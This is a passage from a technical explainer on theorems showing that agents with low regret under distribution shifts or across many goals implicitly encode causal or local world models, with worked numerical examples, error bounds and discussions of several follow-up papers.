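Tasks close to an exception satisfy the theorem's conditions, but inferring probabilities from an agent's choices in them is hard in practice. If the bonus were 0.5 after naming 0 and 0.51 after naming 1, the agent's switch between do(Y=1) and do(Y=0) would come at q = 0.5 + 0.005 × P(Z=1), where q is the probability of do(Y=0). Changing P(Z=1) from 0 to 1 would move the switch only from 0.5 to 0.505. An optimal agent would still reveal the right value, but a very small amount of regret could hide it.

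### What the questioner supplies

The method requires precise descriptions of an unlimited number of interventions, so one could object that the questioner provides the causal knowledge and the agent adds nothing.

The questioner provides the list of variables, the utility function, and a description of each shift, including the mixing probabilities, but not the fact that Y is 0 with probability 0.7 when X is 0. If that probability were 0.6, an optimal agent asked the same questions would switch at 5/6. Since the answers differ when the questions are the same, the information about the mechanism must come from the answers.

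Shifts that fix every variable yield nothing new. Richens and Everitt use them only for σ′, where they calculate the best decision without querying the agent. They learn about the environment from σ, which leaves at least one mechanism in place.

A better objection is that answers about interventions are bound to contain causal information. The causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, shows that observational data almost never determine the effects of all interventions, so an agent that handles interventions well might seem to need a causal model. Richens and Everitt reply that this would follow trivially if the agent had to predict the effect of every intervention on every variable, because a complete set of such predictions is a causal model. But an optimal agent only has to choose the best decision in each domain, and it might conceivably do that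 by some shortcut, without predicting all those effects. Richens and Everitt's theorem shows that any shortcut that works for the full family of shifts also determines the causal model.

The answers may still come from experience of interventions. Richens and Everitt describe two diseases that doctors can cure but nobody can observe directly. A doctor decides whether to prescribe a painkiller, whose benefit depends on which diseases the patient has. If researchers cure one disease in a group of patients and the doctor adapts by trial and error, the doctor's new prescriptions help reveal how the diseases are related. The zero-shot setting excludes such cases, where the causal knowledge comes from interventions that researchers actually carried out.

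Much of the theorem's strength also depends on mixtures. In the guessing task, each answer is a choice between 0 and 1, so exact probabilities can be recovered only by varying q over a continuous range. Without mixtures, the agent would name 0 under do(X=0) and 1 under do(X=1). This would show that X causes Y, but it would show only that the probability of Y=0 is above a half under do(X=0) and below a half under do(X=1). If those probabilities were instead 0.7 and 0.6, the agent would name 0 in both cases, and these two answers would not reveal that X causes Y. Richens and Everitt therefore expect agents that are robust to a smaller set of shifts to reveal some causal knowledge, but not the complete model.

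## How much of the causal model a near-optimal agent must have

Real agents are rarely optimal. If the guessing agent switched at q = 0.72 instead of 5/7, its regret in these mixtures would never exceed 0.008, but the questioner would infer that P(Y=0 | X=0) is 0.694 instead of 0.7. Richens and Everitt's Theorem 2 shows that small departures from optimality generally cause only small errors in the inferred probabilities.

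The theorem concerns agents whose regret is at most δ under every shift in the same family as before. For almost all unmediated tasks with domain dependence, the policies of such an agent and the utility function together determine an approximate causal model. Each of its probabilities P′ satisfies

|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ),

where P is the true probability and γ(δ) is a limit on the error. This limit is zero when δ is zero, and it grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The recovered graph may lack some of the true arrows, but it contains no false ones.

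### The band around the indifference point

The questioner again describes a mixture that applies σ with probability q and otherwise applies σ′, which fixes every variable. Let Δ be the utility gap under σ′, meaning the utility of d₂, the best decision there, minus that of d₃. In the mixture, the advantage of d₂ over d₃ is a straight line in q. It equals Δ at q = 0 and zero at the indifference point q*, so in general it is

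Δ(1 − q/q*).

An agent that chooses the worse of the two decisions loses the absolute value of this amount. It can do so without breaking the regret bound only if q lies between

q*(1 − δ/Δ) and q*(1 + δ/Δ),

with the upper limit capped at 1. Outside this band the agent has to choose correctly, but inside it either decision is good enough, so the switch can occur anywhere in the band. A larger Δ makes the band narrower, so the questioner does best to choose a σ′ under which the wrong decision is very costly.

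In the guessing task, σ is do(X=0), σ′ is do(Y=1), Δ is 1 and q* is 5/7. With δ = 0.1, the switch may fall anywhere between 0.643 and 0.786. At 0.643, Y is 0 with probability 0.45, so naming 0 earns 0.45 and naming 1 earns 0.55. The regret of naming 0 is therefore 0.1, the most that δ allows.

The questioner sees only where the agent switches and must infer P(Y=0 | X=0) from that. If the agent switches at q̃, the probability must lie between 0.5(1 − δ)/q̃ and 0.5(1 + δ)/q̃. A switch at 5/7 therefore shows only that the probability is between 0.63 and 0.77. The range is this wide even if the agent is optimal, because the questioner knows only that the agent's regret is at most 0.1.

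The natural single estimate is 0.5/q̃. The table shows how far it can stray from the true value of 0.7.

| Regret bound δ | Where the switch may fall | Resulting estimate of P(Y=0 given X=0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| 0.01 | 0.707 to 0.721 | 0.693 to 0.707 |
| 0.05 | 0.679 to 0.750 | 0.667 to 0.737 |
| 0.1 | 0.643 to 0.786 | 0.636 to 0.778 |
| 0.2 | 0.571 to 0.857 | 0.583 to 0.875 |

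For small δ, the largest error is about 0.7δ, so it grows linearly, as the theorem requires. At δ = 0.2, the largest error is 0.175, more than the 0.14 that 0.7δ would give.

### Agents that err in less orderly ways

*Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* tentatively suggests that the proof relies on three unstated assumptions: the near-optimal agent does not choose at random, its regret is at most δ after every observation, and its switches are shifted versions of the optimal agent's. All three matter less than they might seem to, at least when there are only two decisions.

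The agent may switch between its guesses several times inside the band. At any switch, the two guesses must be within δ of each other in expected utility, since the agent chooses one just below that point and the other just above it. Any switch the questioner finds is therefore enough to determine Δ_σ, the difference in expected utility under σ, to within δ/q̃, the same error bound the commentary derives.

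The bound also only needs to hold on average over observations, not after each one. Average regret is the sum, over all observations, of the probability of each observation times the regret after it. No term in this sum is negative, so if the sum is at most δ, each term is too. This is enough to give the band, which depends on this product and not on the regret alone. In the earlier example with an unreliable sensor, a switch at 4/7 with δ = 0.1 implies that the sensor shows 0 with probability between 0.575 and 0.925 when Y is 0. The exact method gave 0.75.

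Random choices weaken the result. Nayebi, who studies agents that choose at random, uses the fact that regret in a choice between two actions is the probability of the worse action times the gap between them. An agent can therefore name the worse guess occasionally even when the gap is large, but it can do so at least half the time only where the gap is 2δ or less. If the questioner looks for the point where the agent's more likely guess changes, the band is twice as wide, from 0.571 to 0.857 in the example, but the error still shrinks in proportion to δ.

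### Errors further upstream

Errors grow as the questioner works back from the utility to more distant causes. To find r, the probability that X is 0 in the original environment, the questioner solves

r = (P(Y=0) − P(Y=0 | X=1)) / (P(Y=0 | X=0) − P(Y=0 | X=1)).

With exact values, this is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. With δ = 0.1, the questioner has only a range for each quantity, even if the agent switches exactly at the indifference points:

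- P(Y=0) is between 0.34 and 0.46.
- P(Y=0 | X=0) is between 0.63 and 0.77.
- P(Y=0 | X=1) is between 0.01 and 0.19.

Together these imply only that r is between 0.26 and 0.73.

The denominator measures how strongly X affects Y. If it were 0.05 instead of 0.6, an error of 0.01 in the numerator would change r by 0.2. Richens and Everitt's proof divides by a difference of this kind at every step. The difference is nonzero in almost all environments, so the error becomes proportional to δ as δ shrinks, but the constant of proportionality can be very large. They define small regret as regret far below the optimal expected utility, but how small it has to be in practice also depends on how much each variable matters to the decision.

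So for a fixed δ above zero, the zero volume of the theorem's exceptions gives little reassurance. Methods for inferring causal graphs from observational data have the same problem. Many look for uncorrelated variables, and they fail if two influences cancel, as when one variable raises another directly but lowers it by the same amount through a third. Exact cancellation has zero volume, but with limited data a near-cancellation can be just as misleading. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) proved in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* that, for normally distributed variables, the set of such near-exceptions can be "surprisingly large", even with ten variables averaging two neighbours each. Their result does not carry over directly, because Richens and Everitt's questioner can intervene, but regret limits the questioner's precision in much the same way that a small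 sample limits a statistician's.

### Weak causes

The questioner decides whether X is a direct cause of Y by comparing the ranges for P(Y=0) under do(X=0) and do(X=1). In the running example, the ranges are 0.63 to 0.77 and 0.01 to 0.19. They do not overlap, so the two probabilities must differ, and the questioner draws an arrow from X to Y.

If P(Y=0 | X=1) were 0.65 instead of 0.1, the agent would also name 0 under do(X=1), and an optimal agent would switch at 0.769 in a mixture with do(Y=1). With δ = 0.1, this certifies a range of 0.585 to 0.715 for P(Y=0 | X=1), which overlaps with 0.63 to 0.77. The agent's regret could account for the whole apparent difference, so the questioner leaves the arrow out.

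This rule never adds a false arrow. If X had no effect on Y, both ranges would contain the same true probability, so they would overlap. The recovered graph is therefore part of the true one, and Richens and Everitt show that the missing arrows represent effects of order δ or smaller.

The method can miss the arrow because an agent can satisfy the regret bound without knowing about a weak cause. For example, an agent might believe that Y is 0 with probability 0.675 whatever X is. Its estimate of P(Y=0) is never off by more than 0.025 under any shift in the family. It therefore makes the worse guess only when the true probability is within 0.025 of a half, and its regret is then at most 0.05, which is within a bound of 0.1.

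The questioner could find the arrow with a tighter bound. If the agent switched exactly at the indifference points, the two ranges would separate once δ fell below about 0.037. The questioner would need δ below about 0.018 to be sure of finding the arrow wherever the agent switched within the band.

### A test on random environments

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had one binary decision and two hidden binary variables, X and Y, with random probabilities and utilities. The arrow between X and Y pointed in a random direction. The algorithm was given the utility function and could query the agent about mixed interventions. It located the indifference points for do(X=0), do(X=1), do(Y=0) and do(Y=1), and used them to infer the direction of the arrow and the joint distribution. The baseline chose a direction at random and gave each of the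 four combinations of X and Y a probability of 1/4.

The regret bound is given as a fraction of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. With a bound of 30 per cent, the algorithm found the correct direction in about 90 per cent of environments, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Errors in the direction and in the probabilities both appeared to grow more slowly than linearly as the bound increased.

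In the guessing task, the difference before any shift is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so 30 per cent regret would mean a bound of only δ = 0.06. The simulated agents' choices were also less misleading than the theorem allows, because the agents chose at random between the two decisions whenever the worse one satisfied the bound. Since the algorithm counts choices over random values of q, random mistakes on one side of the indifference point tend to cancel those on the other, unless the band is cut off at 1. This may help explain why the average error grew slowly even though the worst-case error in the table grows faster than linearly.

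The simulation shows that the algorithm can extract a causal direction from imperfect choices in very small environments. It is not evidence that trained agents learn causal models, because Richens and Everitt computed their agents' choices from the true model. It also has only two variables, so it cannot show how errors accumulate along a chain of causes. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) lists the difference between optimal agents and agents with bounded performance as one factor to consider when developing algorithms that work at a larger scale.

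### From an approximate model to low regret

Theorem 3 extends the easy converse of the exact theorem to all soft interventions and to approximate models. If a model's probabilities are each off by at most a small ε, choosing the decision that is best under the model gives a policy whose regret grows in proportion to ε.

When an agent picks the decision it estimates to be best, its regret is at most the sum of the errors in its estimates for that decision and the truly best one. In the guessing task with X fixed, if the model's value for P(Y=0) is off by at most ε, the expected utility of each guess is also off by at most ε, so regret is at most 2ε. For example, suppose an agent believes P(Y=0 | X=0) is 0.65 instead of 0.7, so ε is 0.05. In the mixture of do(X=0) and do(Y=1), it switches its guess when the weight on do(X=0) reaches 0.769 instead of 0.714. Its regret is highest just before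 it switches, at 0.077, which is below the limit of 0.1.

If X is free to vary, an error in P(X=0) adds at most 0.6ε to the error in P(Y=0), because changing X changes P(Y=0) by 0.6. The total error in P(Y=0) is then at most 1.6ε, so regret is at most 3.2ε. Larger networks have more probabilities that can be wrong, so the constant may be larger, but for small enough ε regret still falls in proportion to the error.

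### In what sense the two are equivalent

Theorem 2 shows that the policy of an agent with low regret under all these shifts determines an approximately correct causal model, and Theorem 3 shows that such a model is enough to achieve low regret. Richens and Everitt conclude that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to an approximation of the true model, which becomes exact as δ falls to zero. One can therefore calculate either from the other, with errors that shrink together. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* points out that this equivalence does not mean the agent uses such a model to make decisions.

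Converting a policy into a model and back can still increase regret. Suppose the guessing agent has δ = 0.1 and switches at the least helpful points in each band. The questioner could then estimate P(X=0) as 0.25, P(Y=0 | X=0) as 0.78 and P(Y=0 | X=1) as 0.18. If someone negated X, this model would put the probability that Y=0 at 0.63, so 0 would appear to be the best guess. The true probability would be 0.4, so guessing 0 would have a regret of 0.2, twice the original agent's bound.

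For large δ, the equivalence does not hold at all. Richens and Everitt note that a policy that chooses at random can satisfy a loose enough bound. In the guessing task, tossing a fair coin satisfies a bound of 0.5, so satisfying a bound of 0.5 or more implies nothing about what the agent knows.

Bounds just below this still allow serious mistakes. At δ = 0.4, the agent may name 1 under do(X=0), although Y is then 0 with probability 0.7. The questioner would then mix do(X=0) with do(Y=0) and find that the agent named 1 only when q reached 1. From this, the questioner could conclude only that P(Y=0 | X=0) was between 0.3 and 0.7, and would not know which guess was better.

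## Agents that change their environment and agents not told what has shifted

Richens and Everitt's theorems assume that the agent's decision does not change the environment and that the agent learns exactly which shift has occurred. An autonomous car usually meets neither condition, because it affects the traffic around it and is not told how road conditions have changed. Ceriscioli and Mohan extend the exact theorem to mediated tasks, in which decisions do change the environment. Yamin and colleagues study agents that have to discover the shift for themselves.

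### Why the effects of a decision are hard to recover

Suppose the agent's guess in the guessing task influences X, which influences Y as before. The questioner can still find out how X affects Y, because fixing X at 0 stops the guess from influencing it. An optimal agent therefore still switches at q = 5/7, which still implies that Y is 0 with probability 0.7. Ceriscioli and Mohan use a task with these numbers as their worked example.

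The questioner cannot find out how the guess affects X. Let r₀ be the probability that X is 0 if the agent guesses 0, and r₁ the same probability if it guesses 1. The expected utilities are then

guessing 0: 0.7r₀ + 0.1(1 − r₀) = 0.1 + 0.6r₀,

guessing 1: 0.3r₁ + 0.9(1 − r₁) = 0.9 − 0.6r₁.

The difference between them is 0.6(r₀ + r₁) − 0.8, so the better guess depends only on the sum of r₀ and r₁. The table compares two environments in which this sum is 1.

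| Effect of the guess on X | r₀ | r₁ | Expected utility of guessing 0 | Expected utility of guessing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

In both environments, guessing 1 is better by 0.2. Under every mixture of local interventions on X and Y, the difference between the two guesses is the same in both environments. An optimal agent therefore makes the same choices in both, and no series of questions about its choices could reveal whether the guess affects X.

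This matters for an agent with a different goal. If it wanted X to be 0, it should guess 0 in the second environment, but in the first its guess would not affect X. Richens and Everitt concluded that, for unmediated tasks, the optimal policies for one goal contain enough information to find the optimal policies for any other. In mediated tasks, finding them also requires separate information about what the decision does.

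### The LearnCID algorithm

Ceriscioli and Mohan deal with this by assuming that the questioner already knows the direct effects of the decision. Their algorithm, LearnCID, recovers the rest of the causal influence diagram (CID). Before it starts, the questioner must know:

- all the variables in the environment, including common causes, and the utility function
- what the agent observes, which variables its decision directly affects, and what else directly affects those variables
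- the probability of each directly affected variable, given its causes.

The algorithm also requires that the graph be faithful, meaning that no influences cancel exactly, and that every variable be an ancestor of the utility.

The decision must affect the utility directly as well as through the environment. Consider a sprinkler system that earns utility only for a wet lawn. If someone fixes the lawn's wetness, running the sprinkler and leaving it off are equally good, so the questioner cannot fix a state in which one decision is clearly better. The task still has domain dependence, because an intervention that swapped wet and dry would reverse the best decision. Ceriscioli and Mohan therefore make the stronger requirement that no single decision be best for every combination of values of the other variables that directly affect the utility. In unmediated tasks, this requirement is equivalent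 to domain dependence.

Like Richens and Everitt's method, LearnCID works backwards from the utility and uses indifference points to find each variable's distribution and direct causes. It begins with the variables that directly affect the utility but are not directly affected by the decision. If there are none, it uses another variable with a known path to the utility. While it examines a variable, it holds everything fixed except one path from that variable to the utility. The variables that affect the utility only through what the agent observes come last.

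In an earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) describe this as a breadth-first search, which handles all the variables in the queue before moving on to the causes it has just found. If the questioner already knows the causes of some variables, the algorithm can skip the tests for other possible causes.

The sprinkler example shows how the algorithm uses the assumed knowledge. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's version, the agent sees the month, which affects the chance of rain, and the utility function rewards a wet lawn but penalises using the sprinkler. Suppose a wet lawn adds 1 to utility, running the sprinkler subtracts 0.3, and the lawn is wet exactly when it rains or the sprinkler runs. The questioner knows all this and wants to find r, the chance of rain in July.

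The questioner fixes the month at July and describes a mixture in which the weather is left alone with probability q, and otherwise an intervention makes the lawn wet. Running the sprinkler earns 0.7 either way. Leaving it off earns r on average if the weather is left alone and 1 if the intervention occurs, so its expected payoff is qr + (1 − q). If an optimal agent switches between the two actions at q = 0.5, their payoffs must be equal there, so 0.5r + 0.5 = 0.7 and r = 0.4.

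A mistake in the assumed knowledge would carry over into the result. If the sprinkler actually wetted a dry lawn only 80 per cent of the time, a switch at q = 0.5 would mean r was 0.25.

*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* misstates the utility in its worked example as "D AND Y", which equals 1 only when the decision and Y are both 1. Choosing 0 would then always give a utility of 0, so the agent would have no reason to choose it. The switch at 5/7 and the probability of 0.7 instead fit a utility that equals 1 when the decision matches Y. A later workshop version defines the utility this way, although its explanation still calls it an AND operation.

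### Limits of the mediated result

LearnCID assumes an optimal agent. Both workshop papers describe the extension to regret-bounded agents as work in progress, and the abstract of the later NeurIPS paper mentions only optimal policy oracles. The earlier error analysis still applies in simple cases. When X is fixed, the guess doesn't affect the environment, so if an agent has regret of at most 0.1 and switches at 5/7, P(Y=0 | X=0) must still lie between 0.63 and 0.77. A general theorem would also have to account for errors in the questioner's assumptions about the decision's effects.

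The number of questions is another obstacle. To test whether one variable causes another, LearnCID tries every combination of values of the remaining variables. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's worst-case analysis, the number of questions grows in proportion to n²bⁿN, where n is the number of variables, b is the largest number of values any variable can take, and N is the number of questions used to locate each indifference point. With N = 1,000 and binary variables, that is about 100 million questions for ten variables and 400 billion for twenty, ignoring constants.

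In the AIhub interview *Causal models for decision systems* (2026), Ceriscioli says that the algorithm is mainly part of the proof and that no version is yet scalable enough for practical use.

### Several agents and repeated decisions

LearnCID can learn about an environment with several agents by questioning a single optimal agent. The questioner treats the other agents' decisions as ordinary variables that follow fixed policies. If the questioner knows what each of these other agents observes, it can assign them any policies that respond to all of their observations. Otherwise, it can assume that they follow unknown policies of this kind and recover those policies along with the rest of the model.

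The finished model can then help find good policies for the other agents. In the AIhub interview, Ceriscioli gives the example of a rover and a drone in the same environment. Developers who had spent a lot of time and money training an adaptable rover could extract a causal model from it and use that model to train the drone faster.

This approach assumes that the other agents keep the same policies when the environment shifts. If the drone adapted to each shift, the questioner would also have to learn how the drone's policy changed. Each agent's best policy may also depend on what the others do, so optimising them one at a time may not produce the best combination.

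Ceriscioli and Mohan also apply LearnCID to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which an agent acts repeatedly while seeing only part of the environment's state. The probabilities of the next state depend on the current state and the agent's action. To recover these probabilities, the questioner considers two consecutive time steps, treats the first action as an ordinary variable, and asks the agent about the second action. If the environment works the same way at every step, two steps are enough to learn the model for every step.

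Repeated decisions partly solve the problem of learning what a decision does. The first action now counts as an ordinary variable, so the questioner can fix it at different values and learn how it affects the next step. Only effects within the same time step as the decision have to be known in advance.

The construction uses only the reward from the second step, so the agent has to choose the action that maximises its immediate reward. An agent that gave up immediate reward for more later would not be optimal in this sense, and its choices could mislead the questioner.

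The procedure is harder to apply in environments that change over time. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe a farm where irrigation makes the soil wetter in the dry season but has almost no effect in the rainy season, when the soil is already saturated. Applying the procedure to two rainy days would suggest that irrigation does not affect soil moisture. The questioner could repeat the procedure for different pairs of days or add time to the list of variables, but both approaches require the agent to be optimal in more situations.

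### What an agent must remember when the shift is hidden

Everything so far relies on a policy oracle that takes a description of the shift as input. In Yamin and colleagues' setting, the agent receives no such description. Each episode takes place in one domain, which the agent must identify from the states it has seen and the actions it has taken. Its memory can be any function of this history, and it chooses each action using only its memory and its current goal. Its regret is how much less total reward it earns than the best policy for that domain, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1.

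Their first theorem concerns pairs of domains that share a bottleneck. For some goal, every policy with low enough regret must pass through a particular state with probability at least ρ, at a given time in each domain. The two domains' sets of good actions in that state must not overlap, and in each domain every good action must be worth at least g more than every other action.

Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ for every goal in every domain. The theorem then gives a minimum for the distance between the two distributions of the agent's memory at the bottleneck:

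distance ≥ 1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = δ/(ργᵗg) for each domain.

The distance is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

For example, suppose the agent always reaches the bottleneck (ρ = 1), the discount γᵗ is 0.9 in both domains, the value gap g is 0.5, and the regret bound δ is 0.045. Then η is 0.045/0.45 = 0.1 in each domain, so the distance is at least 0.8. Someone who initially thought the two domains equally likely could read the agent's memory at the bottleneck and identify the domain correctly at least 90 per cent of the time.

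The proof has two steps. First, each time the agent chooses a bad action at the bottleneck, it loses at least 0.5 in value, or 0.45 after discounting. With regret of at most 0.045, it can do this at most 10 per cent of the time in either domain. So it chooses one of the first domain's good actions at least 90 per cent of the time in the first domain and at most 10 per cent in the second. Second, since the goal is the same, only a difference in memory can produce this difference in behaviour. The probability of choosing one of those actions differs by at least 0.8 between the domains, so the memory distributions must be at least 0.8 apart.

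Discounting weakens the result when the bottleneck comes late. If γ is 0.9 and the agent reaches the bottleneck after ten steps, the minimum distance in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.48. After twenty steps the formula gives a negative number, which places no constraint on the distance.

Earlier work had shown that an agent can act optimally in a POMDP by tracking the probability of each possible state. Yamin and colleagues prove that some information about the domain is necessary, however the agent stores it. That information can be very limited, and an agent could satisfy the theorem if all it stored about the domain was "press up" or "press down". The theorem also does not require the agent to distinguish domains in which the same actions are good.

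### Reading the local dynamics from memory

Yamin and colleagues' second theorem gives conditions under which what each action would do next can be worked out from the agent's memory. It uses probe goals, which each test a prediction about the next step. For instance, a goal might give a reward of 1 if the next state is a certain square and 0 otherwise. An action's value under this goal is the probability that it leads to that square.

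The theorem shows that if one can estimate the value of every action under every probe goal from the agent's memory to within ε, one can also estimate the probabilities of the next state from that memory to within 2ε. With ε = 0.05, for example, the estimated probability of reaching each square would be off by at most 0.1. The error is larger if the probe goals only approximate the predictions of interest.

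Two histories that leave the agent with the same memory give the same estimate of the probability of reaching a given square. Both true probabilities are within 0.05 of that estimate, so they are within 0.1 of each other. A decoder can therefore choose one history for each memory state and use its true probabilities for all other histories that lead to that state. Yamin and colleagues also show that planning with these decoded probabilities gives nearly correct values if small errors in the probabilities cause only small errors in the values.

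The result depends mostly on the assumption, because being able to estimate the values of the probe goals is already close to knowing the transition probabilities. Low regret on the agent's ordinary goals does not guarantee that ability. An agent that remembers only "press up" can choose correctly at the bottleneck without being able to predict where each action leads. The theorem also recovers only a local world model, which predicts the effects of the agent's actions in its current situation, but not the effects of other interventions or which variables cause which.

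### The ForkWorld experiment

Yamin and colleagues illustrate both theorems in a small maze called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork, with one arm going up and the other down. The agent sees its position and which end it should reach. The controls work normally in one domain, but up and down are swapped in the other. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the correct end and loses 0.01 per step. A policy that always commits to an arm without knowing the domain succeeds half the time.

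The researchers trained each kind of agent for 5,000 episodes, with eight random seeds. One agent had no memory, another received its last three observations and last two actions, and two had recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step. For comparison, two other agents received a label identifying the domain. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify the domain from each unlabelled agent's internal state at the fork, and a small neural network to predict the agent's next position. They compared the neural network with a baseline that always predicts the most common next position.

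| Agent | Success rate | Accuracy in identifying the domain on return visits to the fork | Error in predicting the next position at the fork | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Last three observations and two actions | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, observations only | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, observations and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
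| No memory, with domain label | 1.00 | – | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent, with domain label | 0.78 | – | 0.00 | 0.52 |

On the first visit to the fork, the classifier identified the domain only 48 per cent of the time for all four unlabelled agents, because nothing in the corridor shows whether the controls are swapped. Once an agent with memory had entered an arm and come back, the classifier could almost always identify the domain from the agent's internal state.

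The success rates also reflect how well each network trained. The recurrent agent with the domain label did no better than the best recurrent agent without it. The agent with no memory fell far below 50 per cent because it often hesitated at the fork or went back down the corridor until time ran out. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to conflicting training signals from the two domains. Their theorem implies that an agent without memory cannot be nearly optimal in both domains, but not that it would do worse than guessing.

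ForkWorld also does not satisfy all of the theorem's conditions. An agent that enters the wrong arm can turn back, which takes two extra steps and lowers its discounted reward by only about 0.04. Since no agent can have evidence about the domain on its first visit, every agent has regret of at least about 0.019 in one of the two domains. The smallest loss from a mistake at the fork is about 0.0195, from staying there for one step. The value gap g can be no larger than that, so the theorem's minimum distance reaches zero at a regret of about 0.0095, and the theorem implies nothing at 0.019. The separation the researchers found occurs on return visits, which an agent that knew the domain would not need to make. The experiment therefore shows that useful memories distinguish the domains, but it does not test the theorem's bound.

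### Planning with a belief about the shift

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, by Ceriscioli and Mohan, provides a method for working out what has changed, which the memory theorem does not. The agent must already have a causal model of the original environment and a set of possible shifts. The method describes each shift by the probability that the shift turns one value of a variable into another. Local interventions are the special case in which all of these probabilities are 0 or 1.

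The agent keeps a joint belief, which gives a probability to every combination of a state and a domain. Separate beliefs about the state and the domain would not be enough, because each observation depends on both. After each action and observation, the agent updates its joint belief:

new belief in (s′, σ) ∝ P(observation | s′) × the sum over s of P(s′ | s, action; σ) × old belief in (s, σ).

Suppose ForkWorld's controls were unreliable, so that each press had a 10 per cent chance of moving the agent the wrong way for its domain. An agent that initially gives each domain a probability of 0.5 presses up and moves down. The probability it gives to the controls being swapped rises to 0.9, and to about 0.99 if the same thing happens again.

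Observations do not always identify the shift. Suppose a fair coin starts landing heads three quarters of the time. One possible shift leaves every head unchanged and turns half of the tails into heads. Another turns all tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. Both give the same result for a fair coin, but if some other change made the original coin land heads 90 per cent of the time, heads would come up 95 per cent of the time under the first shift and 55 per cent under the second. An agent that had seen the shift applied only to the fair coin would have to treat both as possible.

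The main theorem is that for any fixed number of future steps, the value of the best plan remains a piecewise linear and convex function of the belief. Many POMDP planning algorithms depend on this property, and some other ways of representing uncertainty about the environment do not preserve it.

A simpler fork shows what the property means. Suppose the agent wants to reach the upper arm and cannot turn back. It earns 1 for the correct arm and 0 for the wrong one, and before choosing it can pay 0.1 for a reliable test of its controls. Let b be its belief that the controls are swapped. Pressing up is then worth 1 − b, pressing down is worth b, and testing first is worth 0.9. Each of these is a straight line in b, and the value of the best plan is whichever line is highest:

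V(b) = max(1 − b, b, 0.9).

The agent should test its controls if b is between 0.1 and 0.9. Larger problems have more plans, states and domains, but the value of each plan is still linear in the belief.

The problem remains large even when this structure is preserved. If the list of shifts is finite, the method amounts to solving an ordinary POMDP whose states are all the pairs of an original state and a shift. Ten binary variables have 1,024 states and more than a million combinations of local interventions, so the agent's belief would cover more than a billion possibilities. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

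The method also maximises expected reward under the agent's belief, which is different from bounding regret in every domain. If b is 0.05 in the simpler fork, pressing up without testing has an expected reward of 0.95, so the agent should skip the test. Its regret is then 1 if the controls are swapped. An agent that always tests has a regret of 0.1 in both domains, the lowest worst-case regret possible. To guarantee low regret in every domain, an agent may therefore have to run tests that lower its expected reward under its own belief.

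## Bounding regret over goals, and on average instead of in the worst case

Most of the theorems so far keep the agent's goal fixed and change the environment. Richens and colleagues instead keep the environment fixed and require the agent to be able to pursue any goal from a large family. They prove that if the agent has low regret on every goal, its choices reveal how the environment responds to its actions. Nayebi shows that low regret on average leads to a similar conclusion, even if the agent makes some of its choices at random.

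### A family of goals

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. A world model here is an estimate of all these probabilities.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of simple goals in a fixed order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, the robot has to choose the alternative more likely to succeed.

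For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's probability of success falls short of the best achievable probability by at most a fraction δ of that probability. Richens and colleagues call δ the failure rate, but an agent with δ = 0 may still fail to achieve most of its goals if the best achievable probabilities are low.

### Turning a choice into a probability

Suppose a robot can push a sticking door, and each push opens it with an unknown probability P. A questioner asks the robot to turn left or right first, then push the door ten times. The robot succeeds if it turns left and the door opens at most k times, or if it turns right and the door opens more than k times. The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so it can only use the turn to bet on the more likely result.

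The table shows the robot's options if P is 0.3.

| k | Probability of at most k openings | Best first turn | Turns allowed if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | Right | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | Right | Either |
| 3 | 0.65 | Left | Either |
| 4 | 0.85 | Left | Left |

An optimal robot first turns left at k = 3, the median number of openings. The questioner divides this by ten and estimates P as 0.3. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose the bet less likely to win, as long as its chance of winning is at least half the other's. The first left turn can then come at k = 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate is between 0.2 and 0.4.

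In general, let N be the number of attempts and k* the value of k at which the agent switches. The agent bets on "at most k" at k* and on "more than k" just before it. For both bets to satisfy the regret bound, the number of successes must have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) of being k* or lower, and the same probability of being k* or higher. By Chebyshev's inequality, this is possible only if k* is within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the average number of successes, NP. Dividing by N gives the error in P. A goal with N attempts has a depth of n = 2N + 1, so Richens and colleagues' bound is

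|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and goals of depth n = 51, which allow 25 attempts, the error is at most 0.10 if δ = 0 and 0.14 if δ = 0.5. Even a high failure rate is compatible with an accurate model if the goals are deep enough. With δ = 0.9, the error bound is 0.32 at depth 51 but 0.10 at depth 501. The bound is less informative for rare outcomes. If P = 0.01, the bound at depth 51 with δ = 0 is 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent need not know that the outcome is possible.

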